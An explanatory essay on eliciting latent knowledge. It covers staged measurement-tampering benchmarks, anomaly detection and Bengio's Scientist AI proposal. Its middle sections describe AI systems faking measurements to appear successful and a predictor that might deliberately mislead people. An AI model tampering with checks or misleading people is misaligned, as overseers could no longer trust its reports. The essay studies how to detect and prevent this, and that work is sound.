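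An AI system that learns from people's judgments could easily confuse u(X) with their estimate of it. Suppose the system shows someone pictures of several possible worlds and asks for a ranking. One world contains a massacre that the pictures do not show, so the person ranks that world no lower than the others. When a news photograph shows a mass grave, the person ranks that world low. The system might conclude that people mind massacres only when the news reports them.

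The system could instead describe its possible actions and ask people to rank them, without showing any pictures. But people can't work out all the effects of a complicated action, and some actions involve things missing from their models of the world, as genetic engineering would have been for someone in the Middle Ages. Observing people's behaviour can't reveal everything they value either, because many people care about the happiness of strangers their actions will never affect, and no choice they make could show how much.

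Wentworth concludes that the AI system may predict poorly if it plans with the person's model, but that its own model may lack the variables the person values. This is seldom a serious problem for a delivery company, because any good model of a street will probably include parcels and doorsteps. Wentworth makes the same point about trees, arguing that even an alien with a very different model of the world could notice that examining one tree gives information about others.

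That argument limits the problem but doesn't solve it. Even if two models both contain trees, a designer still needs a way to find the right variable in a network with billions of parameters and make the objective refer to it. The argument also treats a person as an ideal reasoner with a fixed utility function. People often revise what they value when their beliefs change. For example, someone who stops believing in ghosts may stop worrying about them. An AI system might have to follow such revisions, which is a different task from translating a fixed goal.

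### Testing detectors on staged tampering

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, turned the vault scenario into four testable datasets in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023). Each example describes a situation and includes several measurements of whether some event occurred. The measurements always match the truth in a trusted set, but in an untrusted set they may all be positive even though the event did not occur. A detector has to learn to tell these fakes from real successes without the true answers for the untrusted set.

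In the diamond examples, the vault is a list in a short Python program, and one entry is a diamond. Code playing a robber and a protector then alters the list. The program measures how shiny and how hard the vault's contents are, and whether a printed description of the vault includes the word "Diamond". In one fake, the robber replaces the diamond with a rock that is just as hard, and the protector's code rewrites the other two measurements to always come out positive. Each version of the task had 5,000 trusted and 20,000 untrusted training examples. One in five of the untrusted examples with all measurements positive was a fake.

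The most successful detector in two of the four tasks used cases where tampering had only partly worked. If the hardness test indicates a diamond and the printed description does not, something has probably interfered with one of them. Roger and colleagues trained a language model to predict the measurements, then trained a small classifier on its internal activity to separate these conflicting cases from trusted ones. They applied the classifier to cases where all the measurements agreed, hoping that successful tampering would leave similar traces inside the model. The conflicts reveal tampering that nobody has labelled, so this method goes beyond collecting more human labels.

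Another detector looked for untrusted successes that differed from the trusted ones, assuming that fakes would differ most. A third took the model's internal activity, removed the information about whether all the measurements were positive, and learned from the trusted examples using what was left. The researchers compared these methods with simple baselines, such as training only on the trusted set, and with a classifier trained on the true answers, which served as a ceiling.

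| Task | Measurements | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Shine, hardness and printed description | The diamond is still in the vault | Four methods beat the baselines |
| Stories about an AI with a profit target | What an auditor would find on the bank's website, by phoning the bank and in the transactions | The company's account holds the required money | The conflict-based detector did best but was far from perfect |
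| Text properties | Whether a rewritten text contains cheerfulness, predictions and a film reference | The original text met a condition that calls for all three | The conflict-based detector beat the baselines but stayed well below the ceiling |
| Program correctness | Results of five to ten tests | The program is correct | The baselines beat the new methods, and all were far below the ceiling |

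Roger and colleagues say in their discussion that every method fell well short of the ceiling on the diamond task, but four methods come close to it in their summary table. The results on programs were poor largely because the language model was bad at predicting whether a program would pass all its tests. It scored 0.80, where guessing would score 0.5, compared with 0.93 for the equivalent prediction about diamonds. A model that cannot predict the tests well probably contains little information about why a program passed them.

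The main weakness of the benchmarks is that no AI system did any tampering. The researchers staged it with code templates, prompts and deliberately faulty programs, so a detector may have learned quirks of the staging. In the stories, even the true answer was just another record, because it came from asking GPT-4 whether the money was really in the account. The conflict-based detector also depends on tampering that sometimes fails halfway. The text and program tasks contained no failed attempts that left strong evidence, and a very capable system might not leave any either. The language models were small even for 2023, with at most about 7 billion parameters, so the scores do not show how well the same methods would work on current systems.

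The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* presents a related idea. A diamond normally appears on camera because it is there. When the predictor forecasts that a diamond will appear in a new case, a detector would check whether the forecast rests on that normal reason. This would remove the need to translate the predictor's calculations into human terms, but the detector would also flag harmless novelties, such as a new camera, unless designers could define which differences in the reason matter.

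In 2021, ARC hoped to make significant progress within a year towards either solving the problem or clearly understanding why it is hard. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026) still described the problem as not fully resolved, even by its own proposal.

### Separating a claim from its truth

Language models normally learn to continue text, so a model trained on delivery logs learns what delivery logs tend to contain. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in 2025 to build a system called Scientist AI. He and his colleagues change the data that the predictor learns from, and Scientist AI would treat the text of a log as evidence that someone wrote it.

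Before training, a process called contextualization sorts every item of data into one of two kinds. A factual observation is a direct measurement, the output of a computation or a proven statement. A communication act states that a particular source made a claim, with details such as the place and date. Nearly all ordinary text is of the second kind. If the Flat Earth Society's website states that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards, the training data will record that the website stated this in 2025 and leave open whether it is true.

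Whenever a source claims something, the system must also consider a latent variable for whether the claim is true. One part of the system, the Explainer, proposes this variable and any others that might account for the text, and another, the Predictor, estimates their probabilities. Training pushes the Predictor towards the probabilities that Bayes' rule would give for the whole dataset. A user can then ask whether the Earth is accelerating upwards, rather than what a website would say about it.

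The parcel log can illustrate the inference, with invented figures. Suppose 90 percent of parcels arrive. Couriers log 95 percent of those as delivered, and also log 30 percent of the missing ones as delivered. For a parcel logged as delivered,

P(arrived | log) = (0.9 × 0.95) / (0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.30) ≈ 97 percent.

The customer then writes that the parcel never came. Suppose 2 percent of customers whose parcels arrived write such a message, and 60 percent of those whose parcels did not. If the customer's message depends only on whether the parcel arrived, the probability falls to

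(0.855 × 0.02) / (0.855 × 0.02 + 0.03 × 0.60) ≈ 49 percent.

The system never has to accept either the log or the complaint as true. Both records are evidence, and the arrival is the event that might explain them.

One objection is that, as with the two reporters from the vault, the variable named "the parcel arrived" might come to stand for "a well-informed person would conclude that the parcel arrived", since both versions could explain the same logs and complaints. Bengio and colleagues expect the system to learn the factual version because one fact can explain many claims from different sources, which makes it the more compact explanation. They also expect the system to carry the distinction over from fields such as mathematics, where the data include proven facts, to fields where it has only people's claims. They present both as assumptions that still need testing.

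The argument from compactness is persuasive when sources make errors independently, as most customers and couriers do, but weaker when one person controls all the sources. At McKesson & Robbins, a real trade in drugs was a simple explanation for all the invoices, bank notices and suppliers' letters, but it was false. A good Bayesian reasoner would keep some probability on fraud, but how much would depend on its initial assumptions and on whether the data contained any clue.

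The method also depends on which items count as factual observations, because it treats those as certainly true. Horizon's software did calculate a £24,000 shortfall at Dalmellington, but the money was not missing. If the sorting process classified the shortfall itself, rather than the software's calculation, as a direct measurement, the system would begin with the same error as the Post Office. Bengio and colleagues want the process to treat an item as a claim when in doubt, and they suggest checks for suspicious data. They specify what the process must achieve but do not provide an algorithm for it.

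The reporter in the vault might also mislead people deliberately, and much of the 2026 paper concerns that possibility. Bengio and colleagues would never reward the Predictor for what happens after people use its answers, so training would give it no direct reason to steer them. They prove that, under certain conditions,

P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R.

They group possible Predictors by training score. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the probability would be at most one in 10,000. They argue that both numbers are small because serious harm would require many coordinated false answers, but they do not measure either number. The result also does not cover honest mistakes caused by too little data.

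In his talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio made a more limited claim about the vault problem. He said the system might fail to reveal something it could have worked out, but a confident answer from it would be trustworthy. The 2026 paper supports this only for a Predictor with enough computing power to get close to the ideal probabilities, and those can be wrong if the data are poor. Requiring the Explainer to state its reasons should expose some hidden reasoning, but Bengio and colleagues accept that the network could still contain information that never appears in those explanations.

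The proposal may be practical to try. The careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours reports Bengio's view that developers could reuse most of the architectures, training methods and text behind current language models. As an early experiment, Bengio and colleagues suggest training an existing language model further on contextualized data to see whether it becomes safer and reasons more accurately. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026). Their first use would be to estimate whether another AI system's action could cause harm, and to block it if the risk were too high.
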